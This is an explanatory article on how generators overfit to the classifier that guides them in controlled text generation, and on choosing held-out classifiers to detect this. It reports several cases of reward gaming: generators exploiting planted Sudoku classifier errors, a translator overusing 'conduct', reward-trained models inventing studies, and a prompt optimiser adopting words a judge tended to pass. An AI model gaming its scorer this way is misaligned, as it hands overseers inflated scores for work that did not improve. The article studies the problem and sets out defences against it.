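# Overfitting to the guiding classifier in controlled text generation, and testing for it with held-out classifiers

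## How classifiers guide text generation and score it

Controlled text generation is the task of getting a language model to produce text with a chosen property, such as positive sentiment, a focus on sport or the absence of insults. One family of methods uses a classifier, a second model that takes a piece of text and returns the probability that it has the property. These methods push the generator towards text that the classifier scores highly. Classifiers are also the easiest way to count how many finished texts have the property, so the same kind of model is often used both to guide generation and to evaluate the results. When one classifier is used for both, its score can rise a lot while other classifiers' scores, or human readers' ratings, change little.

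### The model, the attribute and the classifier

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word), given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text, p(x), is the product of the probabilities the model assigns to each of its tokens. The model generates text one token at a time by drawing a token from the distribution, appending it, and computing the next distribution.

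The attribute c is the property that the text should have. A classifier estimates p(c | x), the probability that text x has attribute c. It is trained on a finite set of labelled texts, such as film reviews, and its estimate depends on which function of the words it learned to separate the labels in that set. Two sentiment classifiers trained on different reviews are therefore different functions.

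The usual way to grade such an estimate is to compare the classifier's labels with careful human ones. Here are invented counts for 1,000 texts:

| | Classifier labels it positive | Classifier labels it not positive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive by human judgement | 450 | 50 | 500 |
| Not positive by human judgement | 50 | 450 | 500 |

The true positive rate is the share of texts with the attribute that the classifier labels as having it, here 450/500 or 0.90. The false positive rate is the share of texts without the attribute that get the same label, here 50/500 or 0.10. Accuracy over the whole table is 90%. Both rates depend on the collection of texts as well as the classifier, so they can change when the texts do.

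Bayes' rule joins the two models:

p(x | c) ∝ p(x) · p(c | x)

Bayes' rule reweights the texts the language model would produce in proportion to the probability that each one has the attribute. Nobody can compute this over all possible texts. The methods below either approximate it or give the classifier more weight than Bayes' rule would.

### Four ways into the text

**Gradients on hidden states.** Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, introduced PPLM, which later work still uses as a baseline. It leaves the language model (GPT-2, with 345 million parameters) untouched and changes its memory of the text so far. A transformer stores a set of vectors for each earlier token, and later tokens depend on the past only through this stored history, H. At every step PPLM runs the model forward, computes log p(c | x) with the classifier, and works backward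 to find which small change to H would raise that number. Writing g for the gradient of log p(c | H + ΔH), the update is

ΔH ← ΔH + η · g / ‖g‖^γ

where η is the step size and γ controls the normalisation. After 3 to 10 such updates the model recomputes its next-token distribution from the shifted history and samples from it. The classifiers are tiny, either a list of topic words or a single layer on top of GPT-2's own representations.

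Left alone, as Dathathri and colleagues warn, this procedure soon produces "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples". They hold it back by penalising divergence from the original model's predictions and by blending the shifted distribution with the unshifted one. They can also generate several samples and keep the one that the classifier scores highest. Guidance strength therefore has at least four settings: the step size, the number of steps, the blending weight and the number of candidates. The last is easy to overlook. By human judgement, plain GPT-2 hit the requested sentiment 19.3% of the time, gradient steps alone brought that to 39.6%, and picking the best of several ordinary samples brought it to 41.5% with no gradients at all. The two together reached 73.7%. (For topics, ranking alone did little, moving the figure from 11.1% to 15.8%.)

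**Reweighting next-token probabilities.** Sitdikov, Balagansky and colleagues (2022), in *Classifiers are Better Experts for Controllable Text Generation*, dropped the gradients. Their method, CAIF, applies Bayes' rule one token at a time:

p(x_i | x_before, c) ∝ p(x_i | x_before) · p(c | x)^α

Here x_before is the text so far, x_i is a candidate next token, and x is the text with that candidate appended. The exponent α sets the guidance strength. Suppose the language model gives one token probability 0.6 and another 0.1, and the classifier gives the resulting texts 0.3 and 0.9. At α = 0 the first token is six times as likely as the second. At α = 1 it is only twice as likely, and at α = 3 the second token is 4.5 times as likely as the first. Running a classifier on every token in the vocabulary would be very slow, so CAIF scores only the most likely candidates, at most 100.

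Sitdikov and colleagues put a negative exponent on the unwanted class in their experiments, α = −5 for toxicity, because it worked better than a positive exponent on the wanted one. With this exponent, a continuation with a toxicity score of 0.01 gets 100,000 times the weight of one with a score of 0.10, though most readers would call both harmless. An exponent of 5 on "not toxic" would give it only about 1.6 times the weight. The method therefore depends heavily on small differences at the bottom of the classifier's range, and the classifier was built for whole texts but is used here to score unfinished sentences.

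**Sampling from an energy.** Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, score the complete text instead of the next token. An energy is a number that is low for texts the designer wants, and the probability of a text is proportional to exp(−E). For generation from a prompt the energy has two terms:

E(x) = E_mlm(x) + α · E_disc(x)

The first term measures fluency with BERT, a model trained to fill in masked words. The second comes from the classifier. If E_disc(x) = −log p(c | x), the probability of a text is proportional to exp(−E_mlm(x)) · p(c | x)^α, which is the CAIF formula applied to a whole text. For revising an existing sentence, further terms penalise distance from the original.

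Sampling from such a distribution requires a Markov chain. The sampler masks one randomly chosen token, uses BERT to propose a replacement, and compares the energies of the old and new texts. It accepts the change with a probability set by the Metropolis–Hastings rule, which favors lower energy and corrects for how likely BERT is to propose each word. A chain makes 8 to 15 passes over the text. The weight α sets the guidance strength. The sampler treats the classifier as a black box, so any pretrained classifier works, and the method needs neither gradients nor access to the language model's internals.

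**Training on the classifier's score.** The oldest of the four puts the classifier into the loss function. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2017), in *Toward Controlled Generation of Text*, trained a recurrent network to produce sentences of up to 15 words from a code that specifies sentiment or tense. Gradients cannot pass through a discrete choice of word, so at each position they gave the classifier a probability-weighted mixture of word vectors, a "soft" sentence. The generator's loss was

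L = L_VAE + λ_c · L_attr,c + λ_z · L_attr,z

L_VAE rewards reconstructing real sentences, L_attr,c is the average of −log p(c | soft sentence) under the classifier, and L_attr,z keeps other features of the sentence from changing. Guidance strength depends on the weight λ_c, set to 0.1, and on the amount of training. Hu and colleagues also kept training the classifier during the process, partly on generated sentences labeled with the requested attribute. This trains the classifier to agree with the generator, so its scores are even weaker evidence about the output.

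*Controlled Text Generation for Black-box Language Models via Score-based Progressive Editor* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces ScoPE, which trains an editor instead of the generator. The language model writes a short block of tokens, the editor rewrites it towards the attribute, and the model continues from the edited text. The editor is trained to raise a total score made up of a term for fluency and fit to the target domain, a repetition term and, optionally, a sentiment classifier's raw output multiplied by a weight β. A larger β gives the classifier more influence over the edits. *Plug and Play with Prompts* (Ajwani, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trains even less, using gradients from a classifier to update only a handful of prompt vectors placed before the input.

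### Where classifiers guide generation now

These methods were developed on GPT-2 and models of similar size, and their published results date from that period, but newer work still uses classifier guidance. The survey *Beyond Tokens* (2026) treats classifier-guided decoding as one of the two main kinds of guided decoding and includes PPLM among its examples. *C3TG* (2025) combines two of the four routes. It adjusts a large language model's token probabilities with classifiers drawn from a set covering 17 attribute dimensions, then revises the text in rounds, guided by an energy function built from classifier scores and penalties. In *CtrlDiff*, Huang and Tang (2025) apply the reweighting formula, including its exponent, to diffusion language models, which fill in a block of tokens in parallel.

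*Generating Reading Comprehension Exercises with Large Language Models for Educational Applications* (2025) describes a system that samples 30 variants of a text, scores them with a pretrained attribute classifier, adjusts the token probabilities, generates three new candidates and uses a toxicity classifier to choose among them. Because both classifiers guide the output, neither could serve afterwards as an independent check on its own attribute. Reinforcement learning against a learned reward model has the same structure, with a score for answer quality in place of p(c | x).

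### Control accuracy

Researchers measure whether guidance worked by control accuracy, the share of generated texts that a classifier assigns to the requested attribute. Hu and colleagues generated 30,000 sentences and labelled them with a separate sentiment classifier, which was 90% accurate on a standard test set of film-review sentences. When the generator's own classifier had been trained on the full sentiment training set, 85.1% of the labels matched the request. Control accuracy goes by several names. Lorandi and Belz (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, call it control effectiveness and average it over three classifiers, because different classifiers can give very different figures for the same texts.

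A control accuracy therefore means little unless the reader knows which classifier labelled the outputs. The convenient choice is the guiding classifier, the one used to train the generator, steer the decoding or select the outputs, because it is already loaded and fits the task. But each method above is designed to raise that classifier's score, so the score shows how well the optimisation worked, and a failure to raise it would probably indicate a bug. Mireshghallah and colleagues write that high accuracy on their internal classifier is natural, "since we are sampling from it", and they use other pretrained classifiers to compare their method with rival systems. Yu and colleagues likewise added a second sentiment classifier, of a different type, to check for overfitting to the first. The guiding classifier's score is still useful for checking that the guidance ran, but it is not an independent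 measure of control.

### Proxy overfitting

The guiding classifier's score is a proxy for the attribute. Proxy overfitting occurs when this score rises more than the attribute itself does. Both rises are relative to the unguided baseline, which is text from the same model and prompts without guidance.

The two rates defined earlier make this precise. Let r be the true control rate, the share of generated texts that have the attribute by careful human judgement. Then

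control accuracy = TPR · r + FPR · (1 − r)

with TPR and FPR the classifier's true and false positive rates on those texts. As long as the two rates stay put, a change in r moves control accuracy by (TPR − FPR) times as much, which can never be more than the change in r. An imperfect classifier with stable rates understates an improvement. With the rates in the table, a rise in r from 0.50 to 0.60 moves control accuracy from 0.50 to only 0.58. Suppose the guiding classifier reports 0.90 instead. Its score has risen by 40 points and the attribute by 10, and the other 30 points are proxy overfitting. The rates on guided text must then differ from those in the table. One combination that gives 0.90 is a classifier that recognises every text with the attribute and also passes three quarters of the texts without it.

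Proxy overfitting differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a classifier memorises quirks of its labelled training examples and does worse on fresh ones. A test set of fresh labelled texts exposes ordinary overfitting. In proxy overfitting, the generator, editor or sampling procedure overfits to the classifier, whose weights need not change and which may have no training-set problem at all. The classifier's test accuracy offers little protection, because the people who wrote the test texts were not trying to raise its score. Even a 99% accurate classifier makes some errors, and a search for high scores rewards false positives as much as true ones. Ajwani and colleagues found that, during training, their prompts soon began to produce text that "fools the discriminator" at the expense of coherence, and they added a fluency loss to limit this.

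Generated text can lack the requested attributes even when the guiding classifiers predict them. In *The Illusion of Control*, Bing and Shao (2026) worked with generators steered by a short numerical code, from which small internal classifiers predicted four attributes of a review. They optimised the code until those classifiers predicted the requested attributes, then generated text from it. The optimisation succeeded, but when external classifiers scored the text, average accuracy over the four attributes was between 41.5% and 46.9% on four language models, against 42.5% for random guessing. This differs slightly from the case defined above, since the internal classifiers scored the code and never the text. The generators were capable of better, as the same trained models reached 55% to 76% on attribute combinations missing from their training data when the codes were estimated from the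 average codes of real reviews. The training metrics looked good throughout and did not reveal the failure.

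## Why guided text can satisfy one classifier and not others

A guiding classifier's score can rise because more of the texts have the attribute or because the classifier is wrong about more of them. Guidance responds only to the score, so it usually favors whichever of these requires less departure from what the language model would have written without guidance.

Suppose guidance reweights text by p(x) · p(c | x)^α, and the request is for text about sport. One possible continuation reports a match. Another is about a war and mentions an athlete in passing, but it suits the prompt much better, so the language model gives it 100 times the probability. If the classifier scores both at 0.99, the war text stays 100 times as likely at every value of α. If the classifier gives the war text only 0.90, α must reach about 48 before the two are equally likely, and the CAIF experiments used an exponent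 of 5. If the classifier slightly prefers the war text, stronger guidance increases its probability relative to the match report.

### Selection concentrates errors that are already there

The simplest form of guidance is to generate ordinary texts and filter out those that classifier A rejects. A held-out classifier B, which had no part in the selection, then labels the remaining texts. Suppose both classifiers have a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1, and their errors are independent, meaning that A's label carries no information about B's among texts with the attribute or among texts without it.

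For example, if classifier A filters 1,000 texts, half of which have the attribute, it might accept 450 of the 500 that have it and 50 of the 500 that don't. A classifies all 500 accepted texts as having the attribute, because that is how they were selected, but only 90% do. Classifier B accepts 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50, so it scores the filtered texts at 82%, up from 50% for the unfiltered texts. The filter worked, since it raised the true share from 50% to 90%, and B's score is lower than 90% because of B's own mistakes.

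If instead only 50 of the 1,000 texts have the attribute, A accepts 45 of them and 95 of the other 950. A still classifies all 140 accepted texts as having the attribute, but only 45 (32%) do. B classifies 36% of the accepted texts as having it, up from 14% without guidance. A's error rates are the same as before, but 950 texts could produce false positives and only 50 could produce true positives.

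Both results follow from the odds form of Bayes' rule. Acceptance by A multiplies the odds that a text has the attribute by 0.9/0.1, or 9, whatever the initial odds, so even odds become 9 to 1 and odds of 1 to 19 become 9 to 19.

| Texts with the attribute before filtering | A after filtering | Truth after filtering | B before | B after, independent errors | B after, same errors as A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
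| 50% | 100% | 90% | 50% | 82% | 100% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% | 26% | 65% | 100% |
| 5% | 100% | 32% | 14% | 36% | 100% |
| 1% | 100% | 8% | 11% | 17% | 100% |

In the worst case, shown in the last column, B makes all of A's mistakes, so its score is 100% in every row and the check doesn't detect the problem. Real classifiers' errors are usually somewhat correlated, so a real B's scores will tend to fall between those in the last two columns.

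Low starting rates are realistic. In the PPLM experiments, plain GPT-2 was on topic 11.1% of the time. A filter with the rates above would raise that to 53%, while the filter's own classifier would score the text as 100% on topic.

### Search can create new errors

A filter can only select from texts that the model wrote without the classifier's influence. Gradient steps, editing loops and training produce texts that the model would rarely or never have written otherwise, and A's false positive rate on those texts can take any value. Suppose guidance raises that rate from 0.1 to 0.95 while the share of texts with the attribute stays at 5%. Out of 1,000 texts, 950 lack the attribute, and A now passes about 903 of them instead of 95. The share of all texts that A passes rises from 14% to 95%, while B still passes 14% because its rates have not changed.

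Selection raises the score from an independent classifier B, because the texts did improve, but by much less than it raises A's score. A search that only produces errors in A leaves B's score unchanged. Most real guidance presumably does some of each.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026), a single-author framework paper, also distinguishes concentrating existing high scores from repeatedly adapting to a fixed scorer. In one of its cases, an optimiser in a production system revised a prompt using a judge model's verdicts. One revision raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to pass. The system's precision at finding defects, which was its actual job, did not change. This is an anecdote from the author's own system, but it follows the same pattern as the second example.

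In *Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation*, Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled version with Sudoku, where rules determine whether a grid is valid. Their generator receives the first part of a grid as a string of digits and writes the rest. They trained a classifier on a million examples to tell valid grids from invalid ones. Among these examples they planted 500 invalid grids labelled as valid, all ending in 7. No other grid in the data ended in 7.

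The classifier scored 99.3% on its test set, but it also labeled all 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. Reinforcement learning against the classifier then raised its average score above 0.8. About 85% of the generated grids ended in 7, and the share of valid grids never reached 15%. A generator that imitated the positive examples, including the planted errors, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. The experimenters had tuned the penalty for drifting from the starting model to give the highest classifier score, so this is close to a worst case. Still, errors in only 0.05% of the training data were enough to cause it.

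In image generation, classifier guidance improves two standard quality scores, both computed with an image classifier. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, asked whether it does so "simply because it is adversarial against such classifiers". They got a similar trade-off between the two scores from a method that uses no classifier gradients, so the gains do not require fooling a classifier. Their result does not show how much fooling occurred when a classifier was used.

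### Cue words and other shortcuts

Most errors in real classifiers come from shortcuts, which are features that correlate with the label in the training data but aren't what the label means. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how ordinary training leads a network to rely on them. Once a shortcut lets the network classify most of the examples correctly and confidently, the loss on those examples is nearly flat, so they do little to push the network towards better features. The network then memorises the remaining examples, where the shortcut fails.

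On CivilComments, a collection of news-site comments labelled for toxicity, a standard classifier reached 90.6% accuracy overall but only 53.3% in the group of comments on which it did worst. Three training methods designed to counter shortcuts reached between 49.4% and 58.1% in that group. Li and colleagues' approach, which models how the text of each class is written instead of only what separates the classes, reached 61.4%, but its overall accuracy was lower, at 79.8%. If a search guided by the standard classifier happens to move text into the worst group, the classifier will be wrong about nearly half the time.

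Liu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Training and Inference of Bayesian Controllable Language Models*, show how a classifier can judge topic from a single word. They fed the sentence "The Italian athlete attended the World War in 1940" to classifiers built to guide GPT-2 towards a topic, and recorded the probability of "sports" after each word. A small recurrent network gave 0.08 after "Italian" and 0.96 after "athlete", then stayed at or near 1.00 to the end of the sentence. A classifier that reads GPT-2's internal representation of the text also jumped at "athlete", to 0.78, but fell to 0.24 by the end. If the recurrent network were the guide, one early cue word would satisfy it, whatever the rest of the text was about.

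Toxicity classifiers have the same problem with insults. *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation* (Zheng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) shows GPT-3 continuations with their scores from Perspective, a widely used toxicity classifier, and labels from human annotators. A short narrative about a man whose friend says he looks "like an idiot" scores 0.64, though the annotators labeled it harmless. A complaint about a roommate who stomps around like an elephant on cocaine scores 0.14, though the annotators labeled it toxic (a debatable label). A filter with a cut-off of 0.5 would remove the first and keep the second.

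Those texts came from an unguided model, but some published translations show what happens after optimisation. Pang and colleagues trained a classifier to predict, for each word of a Chinese-to-English translation, whether an expert would mark it as an error. The word "conduct" made up 0.01% of the words in the training data, and experts had left about 95% of its occurrences unmarked. After reinforcement learning against this classifier, the translation model used the word where it made no sense. For a sentence saying that 66 countries and regions had reported evidence of Zika transmission, it produced "the 66 countries and regions have been able to conduct the evidence". In its translation of a sentence about parents complaining on Facebook after a school sports day, parents "conduct the campaign day" and people "conduct attention".

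In a separate run, the translator began overusing ellipses because experts had left 98.3% of them unmarked. More than three quarters of its translations eventually contained one. The score rose throughout, but BLEU, which measures word overlap with a reference translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 before this training. Pang and colleagues suspect that banning particular words would only lead the model to overuse others, which might be harder to spot.

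A different classifier, trained on other translations, would not be expected to score "conduct" so highly. The basic reason guided text can satisfy one classifier and not others is that they all measure the same attribute, but many of their shortcuts differ. Some shortcuts are shared because they follow from the attribute itself, so any topic classifier will tend to react to "athlete". Two classifiers trained on the same reviews may also learn the same accidental patterns.

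### Text unlike the training data

A classifier also makes errors on kinds of input missing from its training data, where its output depends on how the network happens to extrapolate. Pang and colleagues showed this in another Sudoku experiment, in which every training grid, valid or invalid, ended in 1. The classifier misjudged 1 in 1,000 invalid grids ending in 1, but 659 in 1,000 of those ending in any other digit. A generator trained against this classifier reached an average score above 0.8, but fewer than 10% of its grids were valid.

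The same thing happened in summarisation. The guiding classifier, which was 79% accurate on its development set, predicted whether a summary was faithful to a group of articles. The shortest summary in its training data was seven tokens long, but after reinforcement learning, more than 90% of the generated summaries were two tokens or fewer. A two-token summary can hardly contradict anything, so the classifier was arguably correct to rate these as faithful, even though they weren't useful summaries.

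Zheng and colleagues give the general analysis. Write p_h(x) for the distribution of texts that a language model produces in response to prompt h, and y for the label, with y = 0 for non-toxic text. Let p*(y | x) be the true relation between text and label, assumed to be the same everywhere. Ideal filtering would sample from

p*_h(x | y = 0) ∝ p_h(x) · p*(y = 0 | x)

Nobody has p*, so a trained classifier p_θ takes its place. Training picks the θ that minimises the average loss on labelled human text, whose distribution is p_D:

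R_D(θ) = E[−log p_θ(y | x)], with x drawn from p_D

The quality of the filtered text depends on the same average taken over the model's own output:

R_h(θ) = E[−log p_θ(y | x)], with x drawn from p_h

A classifier that matched p* on every text would minimise both R_D and R_h. A classifier with shortcuts can have a low R_D and a high R_h, because the shortcut may hold in p_D and fail in p_h. In Zheng and colleagues' example, toxic posts on a forum tend to be badly written, so grammatical mistakes predict toxicity. A language model writes grammatical sentences whatever their content, so a classifier that relies on grammar will miss its toxic output. Because every prompt induces its own p_h, a classifier that works for one prompt may fail for the next.

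In the grammar case, the link between errors and toxicity was artificial. GPT-3 inserted mistakes into the toxic comments of a training set drawn from CivilComments, so that toxic comments averaged 6.1 errors and the others 1.8. The test set reversed the pattern, with 1.6 errors in toxic comments and 6.4 in the rest. A quarter of the training labels were also flipped to encourage classifiers to rely on the errors. A standard classifier (BERT, fine-tuned on these comments) then scored 6% on the test set, far below chance, because it had learned to associate errors with toxicity. Invariant learning, which splits the training data into groups and penalises a classifier for relying on features that work better in some groups than in others, raised accuracy to at most 16%.

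In a more natural test with no planted cue, Zheng and colleagues trained the same kind of classifier on ordinary CivilComments data. They then compared its predictions with human labels on two sets of about 1,000 GPT-3 texts each. The texts in one set continued sentences from the web. Those in the other came from a template in which a member of some profession makes a "creative, but controversial" or hateful statement in a heated conversation.

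The classifier's F1 score was 0.54 on the web continuations and 0.16 on the template texts. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of toxic texts that the classifier identifies with the share of texts it flags that are actually toxic. Its average loss rose from 0.64 to 0.99. Perspective, which other people had built for online comments, also performed worse on the template texts. Its agreement with the human labels, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.36 on the web continuations and 0.15 on the template texts. A held-out classifier from the same kind of source can therefore perform poorly on the same texts as the guide.

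Some of the drop may have other causes, since F1 depends on how many texts are toxic and the two sets came from different versions of GPT-3. Invariant learning gave no significant improvement when the researchers tuned it on training data alone. When they tuned it on labelled samples of the GPT-3 text, the best variant cut the loss on the template set from 1.02 to 0.69, but F1 rose only from 0.14 to 0.18 and varied widely between runs.

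These experiments measure how accurately a classifier labels text that the model writes in response to a prompt, when that text hasn't been optimised against the classifier. Guidance can exploit the errors they found from the start, before a search moves the text even further from p_D.

### Complete human text in training, partial model text in use

Methods that steer generation token by token add another mismatch, because the classifier is typically trained on finished texts written by people but has to score unfinished ones written by a model.

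*A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation (2024)* proves that a reward model trained on complete answers can minimise its training loss and still assign arbitrary scores to partial texts. Such models learn from pairs of complete answers in which people preferred one, and the loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores. The theorem concerns what training permits, and real networks may well behave better.

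The obvious fix is to train the classifier on partial texts too, giving each the label of the full text it came from. However, *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation (2025)* points out that the data usually contain only one or a few continuations of any given opening. If "The food is awful but" opens a negative review in the training set, the classifier may learn to call those words negative, even though a review that starts that way could turn out positive. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding (2025)*, which steers models that describe images, also notes that cutting a response off mid-word can lower its score even when it is better than the alternatives.

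Liu and colleagues tried to reduce the mismatch by giving the guiding classifier GPT-2's internal representation of the text instead of the words. GPT-2 was trained on many kinds of text, so a classifier built on its features should work better on GPT-2's own output. On film reviews, their classifier was only slightly more accurate than the recurrent network (89.2% against 88.4%). But by automatic measures, 75.3% of the texts generated with its guidance were both fluent and clearly of the requested sentiment, compared with 34.8% for the recurrent network.

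A third classifier, which also used GPT-2's features but skipped one training step, had the best test accuracy, 92.8%, and the worst share, 31.5%. Test accuracy was evidently a poor predictor of how well a classifier guides generation. It is less certain that the mismatch explains the results, because the two main classifiers differ in architecture as well as input. The sentiment judge was also a BERT model fine-tuned on the same film reviews, so it may share some of the guiding classifiers' shortcuts.

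### When guidance should transfer

Guidance should carry over to other classifiers best when the attribute is already common in the model's output. In the table of filtering results, with identical classifiers, 90% of the filtered texts have the attribute when the base rate is 50%, but only 8% do when it is 1%. The base rate depends on the prompts as well as the model, so the same method can transfer well on prompts that often produce the attribute and badly on prompts that rarely do.

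Mild guidance helps because it keeps the text near the distribution on which the classifier's error rates apply. Wahi shows that guidance can change the gap between the average score and the average true value by at most M·√(d/2). Here d is the KL divergence of the guided distribution from the unguided one, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and M is the width of the range of possible errors. For yes/no labels, the error lies between −1 and 1, so M = 2. Choosing the best of n candidates gives d ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n.

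The bound is 62 percentage points for two candidates and more than 100 for four, which is too large to be informative. The actual change can be much smaller. In the example where 5% of texts have the attribute, using A's label to pick the better of two candidates raises the share of texts that A labels as having the attribute from 14% to 26%, and the share that actually have it from 5% to 9%, so the gap widens by 8 points.

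Staying close to the unguided model does not protect against a scorer's errors when the scorer overrates outputs that the model already produces often. Wahi works through a made-up model with five possible outputs and two faulty scorers. The first scorer overrates two poor outputs that the model produces 3.5% and 0.5% of the time. Choosing the highest-scoring of n samples raises true quality from 0.31 to about 0.68, and quality collapses only when n is large enough for the rarest output to appear regularly. The second scorer overrates a worthless output that the model produces half the time, so selection lowers true quality from the start.

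The method also affects how hard an error is to reach. In the first Sudoku experiment, only 0.1% of the correct completions ended in 7. A generator that matched that distribution would produce such a grid about once in 1,000 draws, so a filter choosing among ten candidates would rarely have one to select. Reinforcement learning had to change only one digit to reach the error, and did so soon after training began.

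Another approach is to make the classifier's errors rarer. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance (2022)* guides an image generator with a classifier trained on images altered to fool it, which should leave fewer easy errors for the gradient to find. On small images, the robust classifier brought FID (lower is better), one of the two quality scores that worried Ho and Salimans, to 7.58, compared with 7.65 for an ordinary classifier and 7.67 with no guidance. The improvement is tiny, and FID itself relies on a classifier.

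## Choosing the held-out classifiers

A held-out classifier needs to be accurate on the kind of text the language model writes, because an inaccurate one understates real improvements. It also needs to make different errors from the guiding classifier, or its scores will show improvements that didn't happen.

The filtering example with a 5% starting rate shows how large both effects can be. Guiding classifier A accepted 140 of 1,000 texts, 45 of which had the attribute, so the true control rate rose from 5% to 32%. Suppose that held-out classifier B recognises 90% of those 45 texts, and let q be the share of A's 95 false positives that B also labels as having the attribute. B's control accuracy on the accepted texts is then

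(0.9 · 45 + q · 95) / 140

With independent errors, q is 0.1 and the result is 36%, as before. At q = 0.5 it is 63%, nearly twice the true rate, and at q = 1 it is 97%. A weak classifier with independent errors instead understates the increase in the attribute. If B had a true positive rate of 0.6 and a false positive rate of 0.4, its control accuracy would rise only from 41% to 46% when the attribute became 27 points more common.

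Accuracy and independence are hard to get together. The obvious way to build an accurate classifier is to train a strong pretrained model on the best labelled dataset for the attribute, and whoever built the guide probably did the same. Accurate models also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% for random choice. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than an average pair, while sharing a developer added only 2 points. (On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the order was reversed: about 5 points for accuracy, 7 for a shared developer and 8 for a shared architecture.)

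### Degrees of independence

| Held-out classifier | What it shares with the guide | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Same recipe, another random seed | Data, labels, architecture, pretraining | Most shortcuts that the data or the pretrained model encourages |
| Same recipe, other half of the data | Label definitions, source of the texts, pretraining | Patterns that run through the whole dataset |
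| Another dataset | Pretraining, often the type of text | Shortcuts from pretraining, or from a shared domain such as film reviews |
| Another dataset, architecture and pretraining | Much of the web text used in pretraining | Cue words that almost any classifier for the attribute reacts to |
| A prompted large language model | Possibly web text, but no labelled data | Errors common to language models |
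| People | No training | Lapses of attention, differing ideas of what the attribute means |

The order is rough because the evidence for it comes from separate experiments, mostly on reward models. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained five copies of the T5 language model that differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each copy five times with different seeds, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on ordinary validation data, with standard deviations of about 1 point or less.

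The differences appeared when one reward model picked the best of several answers and the others scored its choice. Models from the same pretraining run as the picker scored the chosen answers higher than models from other runs, and the gap persisted at larger sizes. Two models from different runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore gives a weak check, and the new classifier's test accuracy doesn't reveal this because it looks normal.

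Splitting the data helps somewhat. Bai and colleagues (2022) trained two reward models on separate halves of a preference dataset, then used one to train a chatbot and the other to score it. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the chatbot moved away from its starting point. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that this design understates the problem because both reward models were pretrained on the same data. Their own experiments suggest that shared preference data is another source of error. They evaluated their systems with a larger T5 model, fine-tuned on the same preferences as the guides, and with PaLM-2, a prompted language model not exposed to those preferences. After reinforcement learning, they found more cases with PaLM-2 than with T5 where further optimisation made the answers worse.

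A held-out classifier built on a different pretrained model exposes some errors but misses others. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) built reward models from Qwen3 and Llama 3.2, two families of open models, and trained both on pairs from the same preference dataset. They gave the Qwen model fewer pairs so that both reached 79.8% accuracy. Generators trained against the Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of test questions. Those trained against the Llama reward model did so in only 17% to 30%, but they left 67% to 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered. Each reward model could probably have exposed the fault that training against the other produced. But both scored answers that followed a user's wrong suggestion about the same as answers that didn't, so neither would have exposed that error in generators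 trained against the other.

It may also help to choose a held-out classifier that uses a different method of classification. Kumar, Paria and Tsvetkov (2022), in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models*, used generative classifiers as an alternative guide because ordinary classifiers can be fragile when the type of text changes. Generative classifiers, like the one from Li and colleagues, model how the text of each class is written. They may rely on different shortcuts from an ordinary guide, but they may also be less accurate overall.

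Research on machine translation suggests that a scorer with a different name may not be an independent check. Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, generated 128 translations of each sentence and kept the one that a quality metric scored highest on average against the other candidates. When they selected with the neural metric MetricX, the score from XCOMET-XXL, another neural metric, rose from 82.3 to 85.5, while the score from chrF, which counts matching character sequences, fell from 57.2 to 50.3. Human raters, who marked errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, found that selection with a single metric was no better than ordinary decoding. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, also found that selection with one neural metric inflated the scores from a related one, which they attribute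 to similar training data and architectures.

A prompted language model needs no labelled training set, so it doesn't learn accidental patterns from one. It may still share errors with a guide through pretraining, and its own error rate needs measuring. Using a second language model from another company doesn't guarantee independence. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no forecasting questions had pairwise correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, because an unlikely event surprises every sensible forecaster, so errors in labelling text might be less correlated. But Kim and colleagues found a similar problem on questions with known answers. Using one model's answers as the answer key inflated the measured accuracy of weaker models, especially those from the same developer.

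None of these experiments compared a guiding attribute classifier with held-out ones at each level of the table, so applying their results to attributes is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since people usually build attribute classifiers in the same way, by fine-tuning a pretrained model on labels. The closest case is Eisenstein and colleagues' third task, which used classifiers to judge whether a summary agreed with its source. There, combining classifiers from different pretraining runs worked little better than combining ones that differed only in fine-tuning. They suggest this was probably because very short summaries scored well on all the classifiers. The same could happen with a topic that has an easy cue word, such as "athlete" for sport, and then building the held-out classifier on a new pretrained model would add little.

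### Attribute Alignment as a worked case

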